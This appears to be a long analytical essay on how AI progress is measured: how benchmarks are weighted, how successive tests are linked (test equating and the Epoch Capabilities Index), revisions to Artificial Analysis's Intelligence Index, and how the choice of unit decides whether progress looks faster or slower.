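METR found no field in which progress was clearly slower than exponential. However, it could look only at fields that already had benchmarks, and it thinks the people who build benchmarks may favour fields where they expect progress soon. Management and nursing are the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, and these benchmarks test almost none of the skills that either needs.

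*Where's my ten minute AGI?* gives examples of short tasks that models often fail and long ones they can do. People score about 73% on the desktop tasks in OSWorld, with a median time of under two minutes, while the best systems at the time of writing scored a little over 40%. Models could already find facts in texts that would take most people days to read. Newsroom America reports that in METR's November 2026 update, models still did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

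Anyone who wants a single rate has to weight these fields, and the choice of weights changes the rate even when the models are the same. For example, horizons might double every 4 months in one field (3 doublings a year) and every 20 months in another (0.6 doublings a year). Equal weights give 1.8 doublings a year, or one every 6.7 months. Giving the slow field a quarter of the weight gives 2.4 doublings a year, or one every 5 months.

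### A basket of what people ask for

Benchmark authors look for hard problems, but most people bring chatbots easier requests, such as ordinary legal advice, homework help, travel plans and recipe changes. The economist Tyler Cowen made this point in Marginal Revolution's *A consumption basket approach to measuring AI progress* (around 2025). He would weight tasks by the time people spend on them with a model or, better, by how much they would pay for each use.

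Cowen strongly suspected, without measuring it, that this basket would show faster past progress than most benchmarks do, because everyday answers had improved enormously since late 2022. He also suspected it would show slower progress in the future, because many of those answers can't get much better. Made-up scores show how this would work.

| | Early model | Middle model | Late model |
|---|---|---|---|
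| Everyday requests | 50% | 95% | 98% |
| Hard problems | 0% | 20% | 80% |
| Both, weighted 90 to 10 by use | 45% | 87.5% | 96.2% |
| Both, weighted equally | 25% | 57.5% | 89% |

Weighted by use, the score rises by 42.5 points and then by 8.7, which looks like a sharp slowdown. On hard problems alone, it rises by 20 points and then by 60. With equal weights, the pace barely changes.

Success rates may understate the later progress on everyday requests. Failures fall from 5% to 2%, which matters to someone who takes legal advice from a chatbot and can't tell which answers are wrong.

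A bigger difficulty is that people change what they ask for as models improve. Few would have asked a 2022 chatbot to spend the day on a programming project, so a basket based on 2022 use would give that task almost no weight. Cowen recognises this and suggests that researchers could also guess how people will use models in five years and track progress on those uses.

If spending sets the weights, the basket has already changed a lot. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October 2026, up 62% in a month. At that rate, one researcher counts for as much as 3,600 people paying $20 a month. The $2,400 is usage valued at list prices, not money anyone paid, and researchers at an AI company are not typical users. Still, the figure suggests that Cowen's slowdown depends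 on weighting by time or by number of requests, and that an index weighted by willingness to pay might not slow down.

### Baskets of paid work

Two benchmarks from the autumn of 2025 take their tasks from paid work. OpenAI's GDPval covers 44 occupations from the nine sectors that contribute most to American GDP. Within each sector, these are the occupations with the largest total wages among those done mostly on a computer. Experienced professionals wrote tasks based on their own work, and others in the same occupation compared a model's output with a person's without knowing which was which.

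The published part of GDPval has five tasks for each occupation, so private detectives have the same weight as software developers. Wages affect which occupations are included, but not how much each one counts.

The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, consists of 240 architecture, animation, video game and other projects that freelancers had already completed for pay. Evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work in place of the freelancer's.

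When the two benchmarks came out, the best model on GDPval matched or beat the professional on almost half of the tasks, while the best agent on the Remote Labor Index completed 2.5% of the projects. Those models are now more than a year old, but the gap shows how widely results can differ between two sets of tasks that both count as paid work. The Remote Labor Index's freelance projects took people about 29 hours on average, against about seven for GDPval's tasks, and many called for video, 3D models or other formats that agents handled badly. Weighting the projects by fee lowers the best agent's score from 2.5% to about 1%, because the projects it completed paid less than average.

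### Research tasks inside OpenAI

OpenAI has also estimated how often its agents succeed at the tasks its own researchers give them. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) groups these tasks by how long a person would need to do them. The figures below, which EconoTimes reports, count a task as a success if the agent completed it without human intervention.

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
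|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Users choose the tasks in this set and can change them at any time. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they assign to agents, so the figures don't isolate the change in ability. The effect could be large. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems and 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models. If researchers assigned only these two kinds of work and raised the share of monitoring from 20% to 60%, overall success would rise from 36% to 57% with no improvement in the agents.

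The success rate could also understate agents' improvement, because researchers may trust better agents with harder work that takes a person just as long.

### Are benchmark horizons tens of times too long?

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that benchmark trends badly overstate what AI can do. For the same models at 80% success, Naam puts the time horizon extrapolated from benchmarks at 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. For the best model available on 1 September 2026, the extrapolated horizon is 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. These ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes and 9 minutes.

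Switching from matched models to the best one available makes the gap about four times as wide, so the smaller ratios are fairer. Naam also estimates the outside figure indirectly, by converting ECI scores into time horizons, which adds conversion error to the error in METR's own estimates.

Both sides of the comparison use 80% success, but the choice of that level matters a great deal. OpenAI's four percentages are enough to estimate roughly the task length at which agents reach a given success rate. One can treat each band as a single task length in the middle (2.8 and 5.7 hours), draw a straight line through the log-odds for each month, and read the length off that line.

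| Success rate | Horizon in March | Horizon in October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 1 h 34 min | 5 h 39 min | 3.8 months |
| 50% | 51 min | 2 h 13 min | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 min | 16 min | 19 months |

The October horizon at 80% success is close to the 12 minutes implied by Naam's figures. The slow growth in that row also fits Naam's finding that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than forecast. But at 50% success, the same data give a doubling time of 5 months, close to METR's rates. Growth is slower at 80% than at 50% because the log-odds of success rose more on longer tasks than on shorter ones, which flattened the line. The 80% row is the least certain of the three because it relies on the line holding for tasks about a tenth as long as those in the nearest band.

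Because the line is flatter, the size of the gap also depends on the success rate used. A model's 50% horizon is about five times its 80% horizon on METR's tasks, but about eight times on this rough fit to OpenAI's October data. A 33-fold gap at 80% success would therefore shrink to about 20-fold at 50%.

The human reference probably differs too. METR's horizons refer to a newcomer, such as a new hire or a contractor. If OpenAI's estimates of human effort refer to one of its own researchers, who already knows the code, the same task will look much shorter. Dividing the 33-fold gap by the 5-fold to 18-fold difference between contractors and maintainers on METR's own software leaves a gap of 1.8-fold to 6.6-fold. This correction is rough because the ratio comes from a few tasks in one codebase and may be different for research at OpenAI.

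METR's tasks differ from real work. They can be scored automatically, a single mistake rarely has serious consequences, and nothing in the environment changes unless the model changes it. Witkin points out that no model in the original study scored above 30% on the messier half of the tasks, those that most resembled real work. This supports Naam's view of how capable models are, but it is weaker evidence about how fast they are improving, since Kwa and colleagues found similar rates of improvement on messier and tidier tasks.

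Real work also includes assignments that nobody could complete as given, perhaps because the request is confused or a file is missing. Naam lists this among the objections to the comparison. If 15% of assignments are impossible, an agent needs to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. With METR's average slope, that requirement alone makes the 80% horizon about five times shorter. The true share of impossible assignments could be much smaller, but a horizon at 80% success is very sensitive to that share.

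A 33-fold gap could therefore arise even if METR's and OpenAI's figures were both correct for what they measure. Naam is right to object when people read a 27-hour horizon as the ability to take over several days of a researcher's job, and METR gives a similar warning about an eight-hour horizon. The argument that the benchmark trend has the wrong growth rate is weaker because it depends on the 80% row. METR could test that argument by timing newcomers on a sample of OpenAI's internal tasks, and OpenAI could help by publishing success rates on the same tasks from month to month.

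Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on the company's model, finds no significant acceleration of AI research and development from end to end, although agents have automated some parts of the work. This finding is compatible with rising success on separate tasks if people still have to do the work between them.

### Choosing weights for a purpose

Cowen's weights are the right kind for measuring the benefit to users. An index built on them may flatten while models keep solving harder problems, and the flattening would correctly describe what most users gain.

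Wages are a better starting point for estimating economic output, but output does not rise in proportion to the score. Suppose agents learn to do half of a job instantly and for free. The worker still has to do the other half, so output per worker can at most double, and further gains on the automated half add nothing. An index that averages scores across tasks would not reflect this limit, because very good results on one task can make up for failure on another.

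An average may not be useful for assessing risk. A single skill, such as finding flaws in software, can be enough to do serious damage, so someone worried about cyberattacks should follow the hardest tasks of that kind and ignore unrelated ones. Someone worried about AI taking over AI research should instead follow the skills that AI will acquire last, since METR expects the timing to depend on them. In the example of two fields with doubling times of 4 and 20 months, the 5-month average is no use to either person. The first needs the rate for whichever field contains the dangerous skill, and the second needs to know which field is furthest from being automated and how fast AI is improving in it.

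## How are successive tests joined into one long series?

To put two tests on one scale, researchers need questions that appear in both or test-takers who took both. Exam boards have used shared questions for decades, and Epoch AI adapted a statistical model from educational testing to build the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

### Shared questions in school exams

If an exam board sets a new paper every year and the average mark goes up, the marks alone can't show whether the candidates were better or the paper was easier. Some boards therefore repeat questions they have kept secret since an earlier paper, and use the answers to those questions to adjust the marks. This is called test equating.

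Suppose the 2025 and 2026 candidates both average 30 marks out of 50, and the two exam papers share ten questions. The 2025 candidates get six of the ten right on average, and the 2026 candidates get seven. The 2026 candidates seem to be better, so their paper must have been harder. The difference between 60% and 70% is 0.44 in log-odds. If the 2026 candidates had that same advantage on the whole 2025 paper, they would score 70% on it instead of 60%. An average of 30 marks in 2026 is therefore worth about 35 marks in 2025.

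Shared questions can link two tests only if they are equally hard both times. The National Assessment of Educational Progress, a US government survey of what pupils know, showed reading scores falling implausibly fast between 1984 and 1986. The shared questions had kept their wording, but their order, their timing and the questions around them had changed. *The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment* (Beaton and Zwick, 1990) describes a follow-up in which comparable groups of pupils took the old and new booklets. The new presentation explained much of the fall. AI testers run the same risk when they change their software, as METR did when it revised its tasks.

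### Tests for different ages

Equating works best for exam papers of similar content and difficulty. But schools also want to know how much children learn between the ages of eight and twelve, and no single test suits both ages. Test makers can give neighbouring year groups some of the same questions and use these to link each year group's test to the next, a method called vertical scaling. Joining AI benchmarks is more like vertical scaling than equating yearly exams, because new benchmarks are much harder than old ones and often test different skills.

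Test makers often link tests with an item response model, which estimates the pupils' ability and the questions' difficulty together from right and wrong answers. They must still make several decisions that affect how much the pupils seem to learn. Briggs and Weeks (2009), in *The Impact of Vertical Scaling Decisions on Growth Interpretations*, built eight scales from the same answers to Colorado's state reading test. They followed pupils from third to sixth grade and from fourth to seventh grade, and varied the item response model, the way of linking the years and the method of estimating each pupil's ability. The pattern of growth depended on how far these choices had stretched or shrunk the scale.

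Stretching one part of a scale more than the rest can make steady progress look faster or slower in that part, whereas stretching the whole scale evenly only changes the size of its unit.

### The model behind the Epoch Capabilities Index

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, introduced the method behind ECI. It rests on one equation:

score = σ(α(C − D))

The score is the result, between 0 and 1, that the equation predicts for a model on a benchmark. Each model has its own capability, C, and each benchmark has its own difficulty, D, and slope, α. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

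A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope depends on how much the tasks differ in difficulty. If they are all about equally hard, a small improvement takes a model from failing most of them to passing most of them, so the slope is steep. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty. A model needs about 13 more ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles with a slope of 0.21, and about 35 more on WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08.

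Item response models in education normally use each test-taker's answer to each question. ECI uses one overall score for each model on each benchmark, because more detailed results aren't published for many benchmarks.

Three made-up models show how the equation links models that have no benchmark in common. Suppose both benchmarks have a slope of 1.

| | Benchmark P | Benchmark Q |
|---|---|---|
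| Model X | 27% | not tested |
| Model Y | 73% | 12% |
| Model Z | not tested | 50% |

With a slope of 1, a score in log-odds equals capability minus difficulty. If P's difficulty is 0, X has a capability of −1 and Y has a capability of 1. Y's 12% on Q is −2 in log-odds, so Q's difficulty is 3. Z gets half of Q right, so its capability is also 3. Z is therefore four units ahead of X. The equation also predicts that Z would score 95% on P and X would score 2% on Q, although nobody has run either test.

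Y is the only model scored on both benchmarks, so an error in its score changes the estimated gap between the other two models. If Y scored 6% on Q instead of 12%, Q's difficulty would be 3.75 and Z's lead over X would be 4.75 units, 19% more. The lead also depends on the assumed slope. If Q's slope were 2, the original scores would put Z only three units ahead of X. Estimating Q's slope requires at least two models scored on both benchmarks, so that an analyst can compare the gap between them on P with the gap on Q.

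### From scores to a scale

Ho and colleagues fitted the equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Testing every model on every benchmark would have produced 6,802 scores, so about four-fifths were missing. The researchers left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks, and the remaining models averaged about seven results each.

The method finds the values of C, D and α that minimize the sum of squared differences between the predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty to discourage extreme values. It doesn't use release dates, so it doesn't assume that newer models are better or that progress is steady.

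The scores alone don't determine the scale's zero or its unit. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty leaves all the predicted scores unchanged, and so does doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope. Ho and colleagues set the zero and the unit by giving WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

On that scale, the capability of frontier models rose by 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), about the gap between GPT-4.5, at 2.09, and GPT-5, at 2.65. The June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet was at 1.81. If that is the version Epoch AI now places at 130 on the ECI, with GPT-5 at 150, one unit equals about 24 ECI points and the growth rate is about 13 points a year. This rate is an average over the whole period, including the years before progress seems to have sped up in 2024.

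Epoch AI has since enlarged the index to 41 benchmarks, according to its *Overview*. It now fits the equation with Bayesian statistics, which produce a range of plausible values for each capability, difficulty and slope instead of one best value. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to qualify for an ECI score, but once it qualifies, its other scores count too. A new model that scored above 90% on nearly every benchmark would therefore have no ECI score until harder benchmarks became available.

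Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 have no margin of error on the current scale because Epoch AI fixes their scores. The margins of error for all other models show the uncertainty in their positions relative to those two. If new results showed that GPT-5 was less capable than Epoch AI had estimated, its score would stay at 150 and the other models' scores would change.

### One calculation for every period

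ECI, unlike a chained index, fits models and benchmarks from every period together. Each model gets one number, so the gap between two models doesn't depend on which models came between them, and chain drift can't occur. But adding a new benchmark can change the scores of old models.

Economists use a similar approach to compare prices between countries whose shops sell different products. In 1973, Robert Summers proposed the country-product-dummy method, which estimates a price level for each country and a typical price for each product from whatever prices are available:

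ln(price) = country's price level + product's typical price + error

Here both terms on the right are in logarithms. If every benchmark had a slope of 1, the ECI equation could take the same form:

ln(score ÷ (1 − score)) = model's capability − benchmark's difficulty + error

Models correspond to countries and benchmarks to products. Economists can compare two countries with no products in common if a third country shares some products with each, just as model Y connects models X and Z.

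The resemblance is only in the form of the equations. ECI uses scores instead of prices, allows slopes to differ, and fits the scores themselves rather than their log-odds. So the comparison helps explain how the links work, but economists' experience with prices doesn't show that ECI's links are accurate.

### How benchmarks get their weight

In ECI, a benchmark has more influence on a model's estimated capability if its slope is steep and its scores fit the equation closely. Nobody sets these weights by hand. For scores near 50%, influence rises with the square of the slope. If ARC-AGI and WeirdML were equally noisy, a score on ARC-AGI would count about seven times as much as one on WeirdML.

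Under the current method, each benchmark also has its own estimate of noise. If a benchmark ranks models differently from the others, the calculation treats the disagreement as noise and gives that benchmark less influence. This is reasonable when the disagreement is noise, but the benchmark might instead measure a separate skill that improves more slowly, in which case the index would give too little weight to evidence of slower progress.

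Each benchmark enters the calculation separately, however many questions it has. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two of similar difficulty would roughly double its weight, even though the models' answers would be the same. Suppose two equally informative benchmarks imply gains of 1 unit and 2 units between the same models, for a combined estimate of 1.5. Splitting the second benchmark into two halves that each count fully would raise the estimate to 1.67.

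The same thing happens when several teams write similar tests. Ho and colleagues think their selection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning, so abilities in those subjects have a large influence on ECI, even if no one intended it. Analysts can choose different benchmarks or change the weights, as long as enough models have been tested on more than one benchmark.

### Where the links are weakest

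The newest benchmarks are the hardest to place. Few models do well on them at first, so most scores lie on the flat part of the logistic curve, where a large difference in capability barely changes the score. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of these benchmarks.

That error can make the newest models look too capable. Suppose a new benchmark has a slope of 2 and a true difficulty of 3.2, but its difficulty is estimated at 3.5. A model that scores 20% on it should have a capability of 2.51, but would get 2.81 from this benchmark alone. The extra 0.3 units equals more than six months of progress at 0.55 units a year. The model's other scores would reduce the error, and better data from later models would lower the estimated difficulty. The model's estimated capability would then fall too, even without a retest.

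Epoch AI's current method gives very low and very high scores more influence than its original method did. The original method treated errors as equally large at every score, so a score of 1% measured capability about 25 times less precisely than a score of 50%. The current method assumes that errors get smaller near 0% and 100%, which reduces the difference to about five times. If that assumption is right, the current method makes better use of the available scores. But it also increases the effect of anything that distorts scores near 0%, such as choosing questions because current models fail them.

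Using a single number for capability can distort the links between tests when models specialise. In the original results, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems, and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. On GeoBench, which uses images as well as text, Gemini models tended to score higher than predicted and several Claude models scored lower. SWE-bench Verified would therefore look easier if the models linking it to older tests were mainly Claude rather than mainly Gemini. Later models with the same scores on it would then seem less capable.

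Even so, predictions based on one number per model accounted for 81% of the variation between models, on average, for benchmarks with more than 40 scores. Greg Burnham, whose analysis Ho and colleagues cite, found that a second number would capture much of the rest. He called it "Claudiness" because Claude models tend to combine strong programming with weaker vision and mathematics.

Missing scores can also bias the links if their absence is related to the results. A developer might publish scores only for the benchmarks on which its model did well, which would raise the model's estimated capability. Epoch AI tries to limit this by running its own tests and collecting results from independent leaderboards, but it added a group of older benchmarks using scores from developers' reports. If those scores overstated the older models' abilities, ECI would understate progress since then.

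### How far old ECI scores have moved

Epoch AI says that ECI values "may shift slightly" as new results come in. Comparing the original results with the current index gives some idea of how such shifts can affect a trend. The table splits the gain from o1-mini (September 2024) to GPT-5 (August 2025) into three steps. The percentages don't depend on either scale's zero point or unit size.

| Step | Days between releases | Original gain | Share of total | Current gain | Share of total |
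|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini to o1 | 96 | 0.12 units | 24% | 6.0 points | 45% |
| o1 to o3 | 120 | 0.23 units | 47% | 4.4 points | 33% |
| o3 to GPT-5 | 113 | 0.14 units | 29% | 2.9 points | 22% |

In the original results, progress was fastest between o1 and o3, but in the current results it slowed at each step. A reader would reach different conclusions from the two versions about how the pace changed that year.

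The changes in individual scores are small. With the same assumption about Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the original results put o1-mini at 138.3, o1 at 141.2 and o3 at 146.7 on the current scale. Their scores are now 136.6, 142.7 and 147.1. The largest of these changes, o1-mini's 1.7 points, equals about six weeks of progress at 14 points a year. That makes little difference to a trend over several years, but it can change the pattern over a few months.

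The current scores also have wide margins of error. Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of 133.0 to 138.0 for o1-mini and 140.9 to 143.7 for o1. The data and the statistical method changed between the two versions, and the original scores for these models used their "high" reasoning settings, which may differ from the settings used for the current scores. The table therefore can't isolate the effect of adding benchmarks.

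### An index that changes its tests without linking them

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, publishes an Intelligence Index that is a weighted average of current benchmarks. The company doesn't adjust a new version to match the old one, so scores can drop sharply when it introduces harder tests. In January 2026, version 4.0 had a top score of 50, compared with 73 on the previous version, according to The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark shows OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google locked*.

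The same thing happened several times later that year. These are the scores the company published for five models, at the highest reasoning effort where there was a choice.

| Model | v4.0, 9 June | v4.1, 16 June | v4.1.1, 1 September | v4.3, September | v5.0, from October |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 64.9 | 60 | 62 | 50 | – |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | – | – | 66 | 53 | 49 |
| Claude Opus 5 | – | – | 63 | 51 | – |
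| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | – | 61 | 47 | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | – | – | 53 | 57 |

Claude Fable 5 scored 64.9 at its launch (Artificial Analysis, 2026) and 60 a week later, when Artificial Analysis introduced version 4.1. That version gave more weight to tasks in which a model works as an agent and dropped IFBench, a test of following instructions, because leading models had saturated it. In September, four models lost 12 to 14 points in just over a week as the company moved from version 4.1.1 through 4.2 to 4.3.

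Much of that drop came from replacing a single test, Terminal-Bench, in which models complete tasks through a computer's command line. Fable 5.1 scored 91.4% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and 52.0% on the harder Terminal-Bench 4.0. The test made up 10% of the index in both versions 4.2 and 4.3, so this change alone lowered the model's index score by 3.9 points.

A plot of the top score as published would show AI getting worse in January, June and September 2026 and improving in between. Raschka, who collects these scores in an online gallery of language models, records the date of each data pull and checks the index version before updating a score, because a change in the tests could otherwise look like a change in the models.

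Some revisions have little effect. In August, Artificial Analysis replaced the AI models that mark the answers on three tests and updated a fourth test. Most scores moved by less than a point, and the largest increase was 2.7 points. The company restated all its published results at the same time, so readers could still compare models on the new version. The problem arises when readers compare scores announced before a revision with scores announced after it.

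One group of tests in the index uses Elo ratings, which come from comparing models' work in pairs, so scores also depend on the opponents, the judges and the chosen reference point. On GDPval-AA, the company's version of OpenAI's GDPval, Claude Fable 5 was rated 1,932 at launch, 1,818 a week later on a revised version of the test, and about 1,720 by September. The index itself used ratings VentureBeat described as frozen at the time of evaluation, which keeps an old model's index score stable. ECI instead lets old scores change to fit new evidence.

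### Which model should carry the link?

An analyst could join the versions by using models scored on both. This works fairly well between versions 4.1.1 and 4.3, because all four models' scores fell by similar amounts. Subtracting about 13 points from each old score would bring it within a point of the new one.

The choice of model matters far more between versions 4.3 and 5.0. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 tied at 53 on version 4.3. Artificial Analysis then removed three tests, added new ones for programming and scientific work, and replaced or revised several others. Only four tests, with 35% of the new weight, stayed the same. Astra rose to 57 on version 5.0, while Fable 5.1 fell to 49, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1*.

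Artificial Analysis put Claude Opus 5.5 at the top of version 5.0 with 58. On version 4.3, Opus 5.5 would have scored 54 if Astra is used as the link, a gain of one point over the earlier leaders, or 62 if Fable 5.1 is used, a gain of nine. Averaging the two links gives a gain of five. A joint method such as ECI would combine evidence from all the models tested on both versions, so the result would depend less on either link. But it would still have to treat the difference between the Astra and Fable 5.1 results as error, even if the two models have different strengths.

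Even a small revision can change the measured gain between two models. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra led its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, by 4 points on version 4.2 of the index and by 6 on version 4.3. The announcements came five days apart. Astra's 19-point lead on Terminal-Bench 4.0 accounts for 1.9 of the 6 points.

The Intelligence Index suits someone choosing a model today, because its tests are current and every model on a given version takes the same ones. Measuring progress over several years requires a series that stays on one scale. Artificial Analysis launched a separate Progress Index for that purpose in October 2026, alongside version 5.0 of the Intelligence Index.

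## Does the unit decide whether progress is speeding up?

Any claim that progress is accelerating relies on the assumption that a point near the top of the joined scale represents the same improvement as a point near the bottom. That might not be true, even if every test were linked to the next without error.

### Order and distance

An ordinal scale ranks things without measuring the distances between them. Finishing places in a race are ordinal, since the winner may have led by a second or an hour. An interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, makes distances comparable. Meaningful ratios also require a true zero, which Celsius lacks, so 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C.

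A claim that progress is speeding up compares the size of the latest gain with the size of the one before it, so a ranking of models alone can't support it. If we know only how three models released a year apart rank, stretching or compressing the upper part of the scale can make the second gain larger or smaller than the first without changing the ranking.

A little calculus shows what a change of unit does. Let x be a score that changes over time, and let y = f(x) be the same score in another unit, where f always rises. Then

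rate of change of y = f′(x) × x′

change in that rate = f′(x) × x″ + f″(x) × (x′)²

If the original score rises in a straight line, x″ is zero and only the last term remains. Progress measured in the new unit then speeds up if the conversion curves upward and slows down if it curves downward.

### One set of scores in four units

Suppose the best models of three successive years score 50%, 80% and 95% on a test.

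| Unit | First gain | Second gain | Apparent pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 30 | 15 | Slows by half |
| Normal-curve units | 0.84 | 0.80 | Slows slightly |
| Log-odds | 1.39 | 1.56 | Speeds up slightly |
| Reduction in errors | 2.5-fold | 4-fold | Speeds up clearly |

The two middle rows come from the normal and logistic distributions, the two curves most often used in item response models. The curves are so similar that analysts usually choose between them for convenience, but here only one of them shows progress speeding up.

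Counting errors is especially sensitive to mistakes in the answer key when scores are near the top. Suppose the measured error rate falls from 50% to 20% to 5%. If 3% of the answers in the test's key are wrong, the best possible score is 97%, and the avoidable errors fall from 47% to 17% to 2%. The second reduction is then 8.5-fold instead of 4-fold.

Scoring rules can also create a sudden jump. Suppose a model's chance of getting each digit of a ten-digit answer right rises from 50% to 80% to 95%, and the test gives credit only if the whole answer is right. If the errors are independent, the model's score rises from 0.1% to 11% to 60%.

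In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo applied this argument to other researchers' reports that abilities appeared abruptly once models grew large enough. They found that many of these jumps became gradual improvement under scoring that gave partial credit. Later work by Schaeffer and others, which Ho and colleagues cite, found that the choice of metric also affects how well researchers can predict benchmark results. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that reported jumps gradually disappeared as models received more training on the type of question being tested. A jump can still matter to users, because a telephone number with one wrong digit is of little use to them.

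### ECI and time horizons are nearly the same picture

Ho and colleagues compared their capability scores with METR's time horizons. They took about 60% of the models that had both, fitted a straight line between capability and the logarithm of the horizon, and checked it on the rest. The result was

horizon = exp(3.69C − 4.58)

where C is capability on their original scale and the horizon is in minutes. The line accounted for 85% of the variation. It can still be well off for a single model. For GPT-5 it gives 181 minutes, against METR's original figure of 137, and for Claude 3.7 Sonnet it gives 37, against the 59 that METR first published.

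According to the formula, the frontier's growth of 0.55 units a year corresponds to a 7.6-fold increase in the horizon a year. The doubling time is 12 × ln 2 ÷ (3.69 × 0.55), or 4.1 months. This agrees with a footnote in the paper, which gives about 4 months, but the main text gives about 5. The confidence interval for the growth rate corresponds to doubling times of 3.4 to 5.0 months, not counting error in the formula itself.

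On the current ECI scale, one doubling of the horizon is about 4.5 points. Epoch AI put it at roughly 5 points when the index came out. Three more years at 0.55 units a year would add about 39 points to ECI. The same forecast sounds far more dramatic when stated as a horizon about 440 times as long.

*Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* finds an even closer match. Using scores read off a chart of Anthropic's own version of the index, it finds that a straight line accounts for more than 99% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. Some of that closeness is to be expected, because any two measures that climb steadily over the same period will correlate strongly. ECI and horizons also diverge over short periods. The five-point rise in ECI from GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.6 should have corresponded to about one doubling of the horizon, but the horizon grew 3.4-fold.

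The choice between points and minutes matters most when comparing gains at different levels. Ho and colleagues also fitted their model to older data and got scores of 1.01 for an early version of GPT-3, 1.62 for GPT-4 and 2.61 for GPT-5. The last two rows below show those scores converted with the formula.

| Unit | GPT-3 to GPT-4 | GPT-4 to GPT-5 | Second gain ÷ first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability units | 0.61 | 0.99 | 1.6 |
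| Doublings of the horizon | 3.2 | 5.3 | 1.6 |
| Minutes of horizon | 3.6 | 152 | 42 |

Many people were less impressed by the step to GPT-5 than by the step to GPT-4. Ho and colleagues suggest that the many releases between the two models made the change less noticeable, and they warn that data on the older models are sparse. But Epoch AI describes ECI as a linear scale on which equal gains should, in theory, be equally "impressive". If that is a claim about people's impressions, the weaker reaction to GPT-5 is some evidence against it.

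"Acceleration" in horizons can also mean either growing gains in hours or a shrinking doubling time. If the horizon goes from one hour to two, four and eight, each gain in hours is larger than the last, but the doubling time is constant and METR would call the pace steady. If it goes from one hour to 3, 7 and 13, the gains in hours still grow, but the growth factor falls from 3 to 2.3 to 1.9. Epoch AI looked for acceleration in the logarithm of the horizon, which is a much more demanding test because exponential growth in the logarithm would be double-exponential growth in minutes.

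### Why the two agree

Lewis points out that METR and Epoch AI use nearly the same equation. METR's curve depends on ln h − ln t, where h is a model's horizon and t is a task's length. ECI's depends on C − D, so the two have the same form if C is ln h and D is ln t. The main difference is that METR measures difficulty by timing people, while Epoch AI estimates it from models' scores.

METR also gives every model the same tasks, so a model's overall success rate is almost enough to work out its horizon. Lewis finds that each extra 6 percentage points of success adds about one doubling of the horizon. The range of task lengths explains this figure, because it runs from one second to about 30 hours, or 16.7 doublings. If the tasks were spread evenly across those doublings, each doubling would contain 6% of them.

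One commenter on *How to game the METR plot* gives success rates of 66% for o3, 70% for GPT-5 and 75% for Claude Opus 4.5. A sceptic could describe the seven months from o3 to Opus 4.5 as a gain of nine percentage points, and an enthusiast as a rough tripling of the time horizon.

METR's formula does not create the exponential trend. A METR researcher replied in the same discussion that other curves produce it too, including a deliberately crude straight-line fit. The researcher attributed the trend to task lengths being spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale and success rates on those tasks rising at a roughly steady pace. Both are facts about the tasks and the models. However, the data do not require progress to be measured in minutes rather than doublings.

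### Lewis's case against every unit

Lewis's argument, published in August 2026, concerns two links between a test score and what people care about. The score has to reflect what the test measures, such as skill at answering mathematics questions, and that skill has to reflect what people care about, such as being good at mathematics. Loose links are enough to rank people, so someone who gets six questions out of ten right is probably better at mathematics than someone who gets four. Measuring how much better requires both links to be almost exact, and few people would say that the first person is 50% better.

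Sprinting ability is easy to quantify, because a person who takes twice as long to run 100 metres is about half as fast. Football ability is harder to quantify. Running speed helps, but great players don't run ten times as fast as ordinary professionals, and there is no agreed scale for how much better they are.

Lewis compares ECI with IQ. Psychologists traditionally rank people's test results and fit the ranks to a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15 points. The step from 85 to 100 equals the step from 130 to 145 because they defined the scale that way. In ECI, the logistic curve determines the spacing. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, going from 27% to 50% counts as one unit and going from 27% to 88% counts as three. Epoch AI assumes that every benchmark's curve has this same shape, though it can be shifted or stretched. Without an assumption of this kind, the scores determine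 only the order of the models.

The data give little reason to prefer the logistic curve. When Ho and colleagues replaced it with a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, the line fit about as well, explaining 86.8% of the variation compared with 86.4% for the logistic curve. On a single benchmark, a rise from 50% to 80% to 95% is a slight acceleration under the logistic curve but would be a slowdown under the straight line.

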